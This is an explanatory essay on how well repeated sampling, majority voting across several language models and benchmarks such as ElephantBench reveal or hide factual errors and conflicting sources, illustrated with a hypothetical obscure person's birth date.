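At temperature 1, how often a model gives an answer reflects the probability it assigns to that answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used this to test OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. About a third of the answers are dates. They asked each question 100 times and checked the most frequent answer. In every model, more frequent answers were more often right. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, frequency roughly equalled accuracy, so an answer that appeared in 70 of 100 replies had about a 70 per cent chance of being right.

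In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue, as Kalai and colleagues do, that pretraining should correct mismatches between a base model's probabilities and its accuracy because this reduces the loss. They add the condition that the model must be able to predict, before answering, how likely it is to give its main answer. They took 50 samples per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first.

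Models trained further for conversation were often overconfident. In one family of models, training on example responses left calibration largely intact, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies damaged it considerably. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the preference training doesn't reward a model for matching its probabilities to its accuracy. Chat models have usually had this kind of training or reinforcement learning.

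### Audits from 2026

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1, a family of OpenAI models from 2025. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course had collected the answers, writing their own prompts and taking 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

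The rank correlation between agreement among samples and a correct majority answer was positive in all twelve comparisons but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The full-size GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate. On GPQA, at least 80 per cent of its samples agreed in 77 per cent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62 per cent of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36 per cent of them.

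A second check would have missed many of these errors. On 28 per cent of the GPQA questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 got a consistent wrong answer, despite using different prompts. Ding notes that some of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied how reasoning affects agreement. Two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights, so differences between models can't distort the comparison. Both Qwen3 models, in each mode, and four other models answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general knowledge problems eight times each, giving 74,944 answers.

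Althoubi measured how alike the wrong answers were with a collision index, a variant of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index that leaves out correct answers:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers to a problem, and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If six of eight answers are wrong, and four of those six are the same while the other two differ from them and from each other, C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. With reasoning switched on, the average C rose in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. A model that answers wrongly is therefore more likely to repeat the same wrong answer with reasoning on than with it off.

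With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right also fell, from 37 to 14 per cent. Agreement still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on, the right one had the higher agreement about 92 per cent of the time on one set of mathematics problems and 81 per cent on the other four sets. Without reasoning, the figures were 95 and 87 per cent.

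These results look much better than Ding's, and the form of the questions may explain part of the difference. When a question has four options, many correct answers are lucky guesses, which no measure of agreement can separate from knowledge. Althoubi estimates that 53 per cent of one model's correct GPQA answers were lucky guesses. A full birth date is hard to guess by luck, so agreement could be more informative there. But both audits mainly test reasoning, and a model has to recall Lindqvist's birthday rather than work it out.

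Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested recall with 22,267 factual questions, none from a set devoted to birth dates. They compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with versions trained further to follow instructions. They called an answer highly confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95 per cent. By their counts, about 3 to 4 per cent of the base models' highly confident answers were wrong, compared with 11 to 26 per cent for the further-trained versions.

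They then resampled each of these confident errors ten times at temperature 0.7. In 68.4 per cent of cases, the further-trained models gave the same false answer every time. In the part of the test that recorded popularity, confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had 10 to 10,000 views a month.

Larger models may not solve this. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 samples repeated it. Among models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. So as models improve, repeating the question may expose a smaller share of their remaining errors.

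### Ten identical answers

Repeated answers are informative only if the user starts a new chat each time. Within one chat, the model reads its earlier answer and tends to repeat it. If the chatbot searches the web, all ten answers may come from the same page.

Suppose a user asks for Lindqvist's birth date in ten separate chats, with different wordings and no web search, and always gets 1 January 1952. The model gives that date a high probability, perhaps because it learned the date from the directories or because 1 January is a common placeholder. How likely such a date is to be true depends on how many people of similar fame the model has learned about.

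In a made-up example, a model is asked ten times for the birth date of each of 1,000 people as obscure as Lindqvist. It has learned 20 of the dates and always gives those correctly. For 5 per cent of the other 980, or 49 people, it gives the same false date every time. Then 69 people get ten identical answers, and only 29 per cent of those dates are true. If the 1,000 people are famous and the model has learned 900 of their dates, the same 5 per cent rate means that five of the other 100 get a consistent false date, and more than 99 per cent of the consistent dates are true. A rate of 5 per cent isn't extreme, since FALCON-7B was consistently wrong about 19 of 128 people.

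Ten identical answers are therefore good evidence for a celebrity's birth date and weak evidence for Lindqvist's. They give the user a date to look for in documents. (Asking a different model is another kind of check, because it may not make the same error.)

### Ten different answers

If the ten answers are all different, at most one can be right, so a date picked from them at random has at most a 10 per cent chance of being correct. None of them is reliable, however exact it looks.

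The model may still have stored the true date and failed to recall it. Another wording or more reasoning might produce it, but the user could not tell which date was right. The years can be more useful than the days. If all ten dates fall between 1949 and 1953, they suggest roughly how old Lindqvist is, although the model may have inferred that from when she was working.

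## Polling several models and keeping what most of them say

A model that has learned a false birth date may repeat it however often a user asks. Another model may not make the same error, so some services ask several models the same question and keep only the answer most of them give. This works well for celebrities, but for someone as little known as Marta Lindqvist, it usually discards the true date even when one of the models has given it.

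Suppose five models each give her true birth date, 14 November 1951, with probability 0.3, independently of one another. All five miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent, so at least one gives it 83 per cent of the time. The probability that at least three give it is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

The table compares this with a celebrity's birth date, which each model gives with probability 0.95.

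| Models that give the true date | Lindqvist | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three, so the majority rule keeps it | 16% | 99.9% |
| One or two, so the rule discards it | 67% | 0.1% |

The rule is meant to remove invented claims, and in this example it does. If the models' wrong dates vary widely, three models will hardly ever invent the same one, so a date they agree on is almost certainly true. Leaving a birth date out of a profile is usually better than printing a false one, but the reader can't tell that one or two models had the correct date.

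As independent voters are added, the majority's accuracy approaches 100 per cent if each voter's probability of being right is above one half, and zero if it is below. Condorcet analysed majority votes in 1785, and *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a modern version of his result. Lindqvist's true date is therefore less likely to win a majority when more models are asked. With 25 models instead of five, it would win one only about 2 per cent of the time.

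### Taking the most common answer

Because a birth date has thousands of possible values, a service can accept the most common answer, known as a plurality, without requiring a majority. If the wrong dates are all different, the true date needs only two votes out of five to win, and it gets at least two 47 per cent of the time. With 25 answers, it wins more than 99 per cent of the time.

The right answer no longer has to be more probable than all the wrong ones together. It only has to be more probable than each of them separately. Aksu gives a lower limit on the accuracy of such a vote:

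accuracy ≥ 1 − (M − 1) × exp(−nθ²/2)

Here M is the number of possible answers, n is the number of votes, and θ is the probability of the right answer minus that of its closest rival. With 3,650 possible dates and a θ of 0.3, the formula guarantees 99 per cent accuracy with 285 or more votes. This overestimates the number needed, since 25 votes are enough in this example.

The margin can also be negative. Suppose each answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right, a 40 per cent chance of being "1 January 1952", and is otherwise some other date that hardly ever recurs. The most common of 25 answers is then right about 27 per cent of the time, and the most common of 101 only about 11 per cent (breaking ties at random). Accuracy falls because the false date's average lead over the right one grows from 2.5 votes among 25 answers to 10 among 101, while the typical chance variation in that lead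 grows only from about four votes to eight.

A majority rule doesn't prevent this either. With five models and the same probabilities, "1 January 1952" wins a majority 32 per cent of the time, twice as often as the true date.

The same reversal can happen when all the votes come from one model. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models from two families, voting among repeated samples hurt on most of the 198 problems in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

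### How alike the models' errors are

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picks.

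Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a panel's weaker models with better ones could therefore make the panel less varied. Some of the shared errors may come from the questions, because writers of multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong options tempting.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The formula comes from survey statistics:

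effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. However many similar models joined, it could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent Kohli calculates for nine independent voters of the same accuracy. The correct label was the one most of 100 people chose, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much those people disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

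Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

None of these tests asked for birth dates, but there is reason to expect the same problem with them, because Kandpal and colleagues found that facts rare in one training collection tend to be rare in others. It is less clear how this affects the majority rule. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured a correlation of 0.47 between the errors of models from different families, and modeled such correlations by assuming that some questions are easy for the whole panel and others are hard for the whole panel.

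We can apply that statistical model to many people as obscure as Lindqvist, with each of five language models still right for 30 per cent of them. At a correlation of 0.47, at least one language model gives the true date for 55 per cent of these people, compared with 83 per cent if the language models were independent. A majority gives it for 28 per cent, compared with 16 per cent. The majority rule discards fewer true dates, but mainly because the language models tend to be right about the same people. If they were all right about exactly the same people, both figures would be 30 per cent, and using five language models would be no better than using one.

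### Five ways to count 125 votes

A better way of counting votes might make up for errors the models share. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five voting rules on five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They sampled each model 25 times per question at temperature 1, for a total of 125 votes.

| Rule | Winning answer |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The one with more votes |
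| Highest confidence | The one from the reply that stated the highest confidence |
| Confidence-weighted vote | The one with more votes, after weighting each by its stated confidence |
| Prediction-weighted vote | The one with more votes, after weighting each by how popular the model expected it to be |
| Surprisingly popular | The one with more votes than the models predicted |

The last rule comes from research on human crowds and can select the answer of an informed minority. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 80 per cent wrongly answer "yes" and expect 95 per cent to agree with them. The other 20 per cent correctly answer "no", but expect 80 per cent to answer "yes". On average, people predict 92 per cent "yes" and 8 per cent "no". "No" gets 20 per cent, more than predicted, so the rule selects it as the "surprisingly popular" answer. In principle,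 the rule could select Lindqvist's true date, but the models that gave that date would also have to predict that the others would get it wrong.

Every question had two possible answers. The researchers used 100 questions each on general facts, common sense and events after the models' training data ended, plus 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. No rule consistently beat a single sample. On the questions about later events, every rule did about as well as chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answer that was *less* popular than predicted was right 80 per cent of the time, so the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the other answer, was usually wrong.

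The models were better at predicting what other models would answer than at judging whether an answer was correct. Their stated confidence was also a poor guide to correctness, so weighting votes by it didn't help.

These results rule out a large, dependable gain, but not a small one, because each score was based on 100 questions and had a margin of error of about 8 to 10 percentage points either way. Voting sometimes seemed to help. A majority vote among only the 25 samples from GPT-oss-20B, a small open OpenAI model, scored 79.9 per cent on the factual questions, compared with 74.0 per cent for a single sample. For the larger GPT-oss-120B, both figures were about 80 per cent. The very low scores on Humanity's Last Exam are less surprising given that its compilers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer.

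Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then tested models on questions with no factual content. They gave the models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D for each one. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected from how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for one letter can't explain the result. The models must have been responding to the strings in similar ways. Models that have no information about Lindqvist might likewise give the same date.

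### A vote against the best model

A majority vote can also be less accurate than one of the models voting. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web search on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

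The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, the lowest of which scored 0.577. So someone who didn't know which model was best would probably have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random, though anyone able to find out would have done better still with Gemini alone.

At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that no voting rule can recover them without supervision. The figure is weak evidence of knowledge because, with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing independently at random would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. Birth dates would be a better test, because at least one of 15 random guesses among 3,650 dates would be right only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

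Kohli's panel of nine models had the same difficulty. It scored 72.0 per cent on the main set of sentences, against 71.8 for its best member, but scored lower than the best member on two other sets (77.7 against 84.2 per cent, and 88.7 against 91.2). Kohli also tried giving more accurate models more weight. This and another standard method closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real panel and a panel of independent models, even with access to the correct answers.

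### Panels that do help

Liu makes the strongest case for asking several models. In Liu's experiment, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each answered the 30 mathematics problems of AIME 2024 once, without seeing the others' work. Their most common answer was right on 70 per cent of the problems, compared with 43 per cent for the most common of 32 answers from Qwen3-235B alone.

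Liu attributes this to different models making different mistakes, which spreads their wrong votes over many answers while their correct votes go to the same one. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different models from the Qwen family and 0.47 for models from different families. In another comparison, with the number of votes and the average accuracy held equal, a panel of different models beat one model sampled repeatedly by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on AIME 2024. Those figures are rough because the test has only 30 problems.

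No vote can correct an error that the whole panel makes. Liu calls the share of questions on which all the models give the same wrong answer the shared-error floor. It is

floor = sᴹ × P(all M models are wrong)

where s is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the one false answer that attracts the others. With five models and s = 0.5, about 3 per cent of the questions that all of them miss end in a unanimous false answer. At s = 0.9, 59 per cent do.

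| Test | Unanimous but wrong, share of all questions | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge questions with up to ten options | 14.3% | 70.2% |

Liu concludes that models share few errors in mathematics and more in science, but the floor was higher on a set of olympiad mathematics problems (4.0 per cent) than on GPQA. The panel got only 37 per cent of GPQA right, which is low for models of this generation, so the test set-up may have affected the results. Liu concedes that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability, as happened with Colombian law.

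It may be possible to choose a panel whose members share fewer errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models write, using their replies to 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed the replies, much as a computer compresses a file. Two replies share patterns if they take up less space compressed together than compressed separately. After allowing for length and how often each character occurs, they found that models whose replies shared fewer patterns also tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, though the relationship was modest.

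They then scored all 501,942 possible panels of five and picked the most varied. Each panel abstained unless at least three members agreed on an answer. The varied panels gave slightly more right answers and about a tenth fewer wrong ones than equally capable panels, but most of the errors remained.

A program can also learn when to overrule the majority. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained one on three small open models' replies to about 3,200 questions with known answers. It uses how similar the replies are, how good their reasoning seems, how confident each model is and which model gave each reply. On 800 new questions, it was right 60.3 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent for the best single model on each test and 52.2 per cent for a majority vote.

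Kallem's examples of this are less convincing than the scores, because they show two models with good answers in the minority, which can't happen in a panel of three. The method also needs training questions that have known answers and resemble the questions it will be used on. A developer could train it on celebrities' birth dates, but it might then learn that agreement is nearly always right, which would mislead it on questions about Lindqvist.

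Sometimes a user only wants to know whether to distrust an answer. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reports that comparing a model's answers with those of a second model detects hallucinations better than resampling the first model alone, even if the second model is weaker. To save money, its method uses the second model only when the first model's answers are moderately consistent. It would therefore skip the check if the first model gave the same false date every time.

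### What agreement on a date is worth

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues chose two-option questions because votes on them are easy to count, and argue that such questions favour voting. But voting may work better on birth dates, because two models that are only guessing will agree half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on a full date, unless something biases them toward the same one.

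Suppose two independent models each know an answer with probability 0.3 and otherwise guess. The table shows how strongly their agreement would support an answer in three situations. In the third, each model gives "1 January 1952" with probability 0.4, as before.

| Question | Both right | Both wrong with the same answer | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 42% | 12% | 78% |
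| Birth date, guesses spread over 3,650 days | 9% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| Birth date, with a false date that attracts guesses | 9% | 16% | 36% |

Agreement on a date can therefore be much stronger or much weaker evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no answer, depending on whether the models could have got the date from a common source of error. In Lindqvist's case they could have, since three directories give 1 January 1952.

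Models can give the same wrong answer even when many answers are possible. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with open answers. On 53 per cent of the problems that more than one model got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. They more likely made the same mistake in their working, as students do, than learned the answer from the same web page. Invented birth dates may vary more because they don't come from a calculation, but nobody in these studies measured that.

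Software that only counts votes treats all agreement alike, but the date itself can suggest where the models got it. Two models that both give 14 November 1951 very likely got it from a text about Lindqvist, whereas two that both give 1 January 1952 may have copied a placeholder or generated one themselves.

### Two products that combine answers

Tomedes, a translation company, offers a free tool that summarises AI models' output about a named person. According to Tomedes' *What Does AI Know About Me?*, the tool compares the output of several leading models, and "only the most-agreed version appears in your results". It also filters out weak or speculative results. The company says this independently verifies each record, but matching outputs may just contain the same error. Tomedes warns users that the summary may be inaccurate and that they shouldn't rely on it alone for legal or hiring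 decisions.

"Most-agreed" could mean either a majority or a plurality. A promotional article in Robotics & Automation News describes a majority rule, in which the software splits each reply into segments, keeps the versions that most models agree on and drops the rest. If two of five models gave Lindqvist's true birth date and the other three gave three different false dates, a majority rule would omit the date, while a plurality rule would keep the true one. If the other three all gave 1 January 1952, both rules would keep that false date.

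Microsoft takes a different approach in Model Council, a mode of its Researcher agent that was in early access when the company described it. Model Council gives the same question to a GPT model and a Claude model, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ, and what only one of them found. If only one report gave 14 November 1951, the user could still see that date and look for the obituary.

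## Two documented dates, one remembered: the ElephantBench experiment

A vote among several models drops the less common date. A single model can also drop it if the model was trained on pages that disagree and reports only one version. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses the term intra-memory conflict for contradictions that a model absorbed from its training data. It describes an earlier test, DynamicQA, which measured how much a model's answers vary in meaning when a fact changes over time or depends on viewpoint. Someone who asks once can't see that variation, and learns of a disagreement only if the reply mentions it.

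Zhuoshi Pan and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, tested whether models mention it. *Blind Men and the Elephant* describes their test, ElephantBench, named after the parable in which each blind man touches a different part of the animal. The test has 1,094 closed-book questions, each with two documented answers.

### Finding pages that disagree

Developers usually run web pages through a quality filter and leave out those with low scores. Pan and colleagues applied a common filter to a public collection of web pages and kept only the low-scoring ones. They expected these pages to contain rare facts that developers are less likely to repeat deliberately during training.

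They then arranged the pages in a graph. A support edge joins two pages that agree on a fact about the same subject, and a conflict edge joins two pages that give incompatible versions of it. For Marta Lindqvist, support edges would join the three directories to one another, and conflict edges would join the obituary to each directory.

A million pages form about 500 billion pairs, too many for a language model to read, so Qwen3.6-27B, an open Chinese model, first labelled each page by topic. Comparing only pages on the same topic left at most 6.6 per cent of all pairs. Another program added pairs of pages on different topics that mentioned the same name or event. Qwen3.6-27B then read both pages in each selected pair and classified them as supporting each other, conflicting or neither.

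In one conflict, the film database IMDb gave Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910, and a website of quotations gave 27 August. For each sampled conflict, the researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, read the two pages and their supporting pages and write two questions. Here, one question names Mother Teresa and asks for her birth date, while the other describes her as the nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and won the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize.

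This produced 8,254 questions from 4,127 conflict edges. A language model checked that the pages gave both answers. A second model searched the web for authoritative sources, independent of the original pages, that supported each answer. The researchers then reviewed the evidence and rejected questions that confused two subjects or gave away an answer. After they removed duplicates, 13 per cent of the questions remained.

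The sample is smaller than it looks, because the 1,094 questions come from only 402 underlying conflicts, and some of those overlap. At least ten questions in the dataset that accompanies *Blind Men and the Elephant* are about the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic, with several different pairs of accepted figures.

ElephantBench tests facts that are better documented than those about Lindqvist. Its filter selects obscure pages, but its web check favours subjects that reputable sources also cover, and the dataset includes people as well known as Mother Teresa, Leo Tolstoy and William Shakespeare. Lindqvist would fail the web check. Only her obituary gives 14 November 1951, so no independent source could confirm it. The directories that give 1 January 1952 all copied one database, and the check's instructions rule out circular reposting.

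### Complete, partial and failed recall

The prompt tells each model to answer from memory. If it recalls that reputable sources disagree, it should state all the values it remembers. If it knows only one, it should give that one, and if it knows none, it should say so. GPT-5.6-Sol then grades the reply. If there were a question about Lindqvist's birth date, the grades would work like this:

| Grade | What the reply contains | Example |
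|---|---|---|
| Complete recall | Both accounts and no wrong answer | "14 November 1951, though some sources give 1 January 1952" |
| Partial recall | One account and no wrong answer | "1 January 1952" |
| Failed recall | Neither account, or a wrong answer | "9 August 1951" or "I don't know" |

C, P and F are the shares of replies with each grade. Pan and colleagues also calculate conditional completeness, which leaves out the failures:

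K = C / (C + P)

It is the share of replies with both accounts among those that earned at least partial credit. None of these measures depends on which account is true, so a model that gave only Lindqvist's false date would get the same grade as one that gave only the true date.

Three of the researchers graded a sample of replies from four leading models and agreed with the automatic grader, GPT-5.6-Sol, on 90 to 93 per cent of them. Complete recall was on average 1.4 percentage points higher under the automatic grades than under the human ones.

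The test also gives models more help than most users would. Few people invite a chatbot to list conflicting dates, as the prompt does, and some of the questions give even more help. One question about Mother Teresa nearly gives away the disagreement by contrasting sources on her birth with those that cite her baptism date as her true birthday. In ordinary use, models would probably mention a second date less often.

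### Larger models often add only one account

Pan and colleagues tested 32 models. The table shows the three with the highest complete recall, along with five sizes of Qwen3.5. The number after "Qwen3.5" is the parameter count in billions.

| Model | Complete (C) | Partial (P) | Failed (F) | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% | 53.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% | 51.5% |
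| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28.2% | 57.2% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.5% | 55.5% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% | 8.8% |

The best models nearly always gave at least one documented answer, but gave both only about half the time. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3.5 model, the share of replies with neither answer fell by 73 percentage points. The share with both rose by 31 points and the share with only one rose by 42, so more than half of the improvement came from replies that gave only one answer.

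Complete recall also depends on factors other than size. Qwen3.6-27B has the same number of parameters as the older Qwen3.5-27B, but its complete recall was 10.2 per cent, about half the older model's. It failed only slightly more often (28 per cent against 25), so the two models differed mainly in how often they gave the second account.

Complete recall also varied with the kind of disagreement. Averaged over all the models, it was 38.9 per cent when sources had measured or estimated something differently, but 18.0 per cent when they reported different facts. Lindqvist's two birth dates would belong to the second group. Eight leading models did about equally well whether the question named its subject or described it, so trouble identifying the subject probably explains little of the gap.

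For Mother Teresa's birth date, 18 of the 32 models gave both dates, 13 gave one and one failed. The replies with both dates typically explained that she was born on 26 August and baptised on 27 August, which she regarded as her "true birthday". A model could learn both dates from one sentence containing that explanation. Questions without such a well-known explanation can be much harder. Sources date Mary Leakey's discovery of the Laetoli footprints to either 1975 or 1978, and no model gave both years, although 25 gave one.

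### Pages for the majority and the minority

To see how exposure affects recall, Pan and colleagues counted the pages in their public web collection that supported each account, leaving out the pages from which they had built the question. The account with more pages is the majority account, and the other is the minority account. They converted each count N into a standardised score:

z = (log(1 + N) − μ) / σ

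Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log(1 + N) across the questions, calculated separately for majority and minority accounts. Because of the logarithm, going from one page to three counts as much as going from nine to 19. They then fitted a linear regression for each of the three grades:

Y = α + β_maj × z_maj + β_min × z_min + ε

Y is the share of models that received the grade on a question, α is a constant, and ε is the part of Y that the page counts don't explain. Each β is the change in Y when one account's score rises by one standard deviation and the other's stays the same.

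| One standard deviation more pages for | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority account | −4.0 points | +14.2 points | −10.2 points |
| The minority account | +15.1 points | −15.4 points | +0.3 points |

When the majority account appears on more pages, models fail less often, but the additional successes are partial. When the minority account appears on more pages, complete recall is more common and partial recall less common, while the failure rate is almost the same. If the same pattern held for Lindqvist, another directory with the false date would make a model more likely to give some documented date, while a second obituary would make it more likely to mention the true date as well.

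These are correlations, and the page counts may stand in for something else. When a disagreement is well known, people write pages that explain it and mention both dates. Such pages could raise the minority count and also teach models directly that sources disagree. The counts come from a single public collection, and developers may have left some of these pages out of their training data or repeated others many times.

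Experiments with invented people avoid some of these problems. In *Formality is Favored*, researchers trained Llama 2 7B on two conflicting sets of details about each person. Five biographies in the style of a newspaper gave one set, and five in the style of a novel gave the other. The model gave the newspaper-style birth date a higher probability than the novel-style one for 80 per cent of people. This fell to 57 per cent when the test sentences were also in the style of a novel.

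The researchers then added invented newspaper names to the biographies. For some people, most of the additional biographies agreed with one group of newspapers. For others, there was only one biography from each group, and the model tended to favour the version from the newspapers that had agreed with the majority about other people. The effect grew with the size of the majority. A ratio of nine to one in favour of novels reversed the model's preference for newspaper style.

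A model can therefore learn which kinds of text usually agree with the rest of its training data, and use this for a person it has read little about. It might favor Lindqvist's obituary if the obituary is written like a newspaper article. But the experiment did not compare one newspaper text with three directory entries, so it doesn't show whether a text's style would outweigh the number of texts that disagree with it.

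### Missing from memory or missing from the reply

A partial answer doesn't show whether the model has stored the other account. *Where Knowledge Collides* offers some evidence that a model can store both. Researchers trained models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two that named different universities or employers. For comparison, they trained copies of the models without the second biographies.

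A network processes text in successive layers, and the researchers estimated the model's most likely answer after each one. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, both copies became more certain until about layer 40. After that, the copy trained on consistent biographies became more certain still, while the second copy became less certain as the competing answer gained probability. The researchers also replaced part of that second copy's internal state at a single layer with the corresponding part from the consistent copy. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer to the other version in about 21 per cent of cases. The replacement worked much less often on real facts.

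So a model that names one university may have stored the other too. But these models were trained specifically on the conflicting biographies. A commercial model whose training data included Lindqvist's obituary only once may not have stored a second date.

The ElephantBench results also suggest that models leave out accounts they have stored. GPT-5.6-Sol's complete recall was 14.0 percentage points higher with reasoning set to high than with reasoning off or at its lowest available setting. The model had probably already stored many of the additional accounts, as with the WikiProfile facts that models recalled only with thinking. For Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the gains were between 0.7 and 4.4 points.

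Reasoning sometimes had the opposite effect. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-2B gave 1818 as the birth year of the abolitionist Frederick Douglass and added that some sources suggest 1817. With reasoning, it gave only 1818 and stated that biographies and official records consistently confirm it. Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning dated Marilyn Monroe's death to 5 August 1962 and mentioned 4 August as an alternative. With reasoning, it gave only 5 August and stated that no reputable source gave a different date.

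In both cases the model treated the more common account as a consensus. It omitted the second date and falsely assured the user that there was no disagreement. Pan and colleagues conclude that reasoning can suppress the less prominent account in small models. That is a plausible reading of these two replies, but the overall effect was tiny. Complete recall fell by 0.64 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.37 in the 4-billion one, or about seven and four questions out of 1,094. In other models, changing only the temperature moved complete recall by up to 0.46 points, so the declines could be chance.

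### The best of 32 replies

Different models recalled both accounts on different questions. Pan and colleagues calculated the results of always picking the best reply from a pool of models. They started with Kimi-K3 and repeatedly added the model that improved the results most. Complete recall rose from 52.4 to 81.2 per cent, and failures fell to zero. The last nine of the 32 models added no complete answers.

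On the remaining 206 questions, no model gave both accounts. The pool may still have contained both, with one model giving the first account and another the second. Picking the single best reply gives no credit for accounts split between models.

Nobody could use this method to look up an unknown birth date, because picking the best reply requires the answer key. A majority vote would often drop the minority account, because the average model gave both accounts on only 25 per cent of the questions. Mother Teresa is an exception, because more than half of the models gave both of her dates.

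### Verified accounts can be false

"Verified" here means that the checks found sources for an account, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that those sources may contain errors or misinformation. Three questions in the *Blind Men and the Elephant* dataset ask where Barack Obama was born, and they accept both Honolulu (or the United States) and Mombasa (or Kenya). Obama was born in Honolulu, and the claim about Kenya is a conspiracy theory. A model gets the same partial credit for answering only "Honolulu" as for answering only "Mombasa". It would probably get full credit for a useful reply, such as that Obama was born in Honolulu and that some people falsely claim he was born in Kenya, but it could also get full credit for presenting the two places as equally credible.

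Other pairs of dates don't contradict each other. Tolstoy's two birth dates, 28 August and 9 September 1828, are the same day in the old Russian calendar and the modern one. One of Shakespeare's two dates, 26 April 1564, is the date of his baptism. A model that gives only one date in such cases may have left out a calendar conversion or a baptism date rather than a competing claim about when the person was born.

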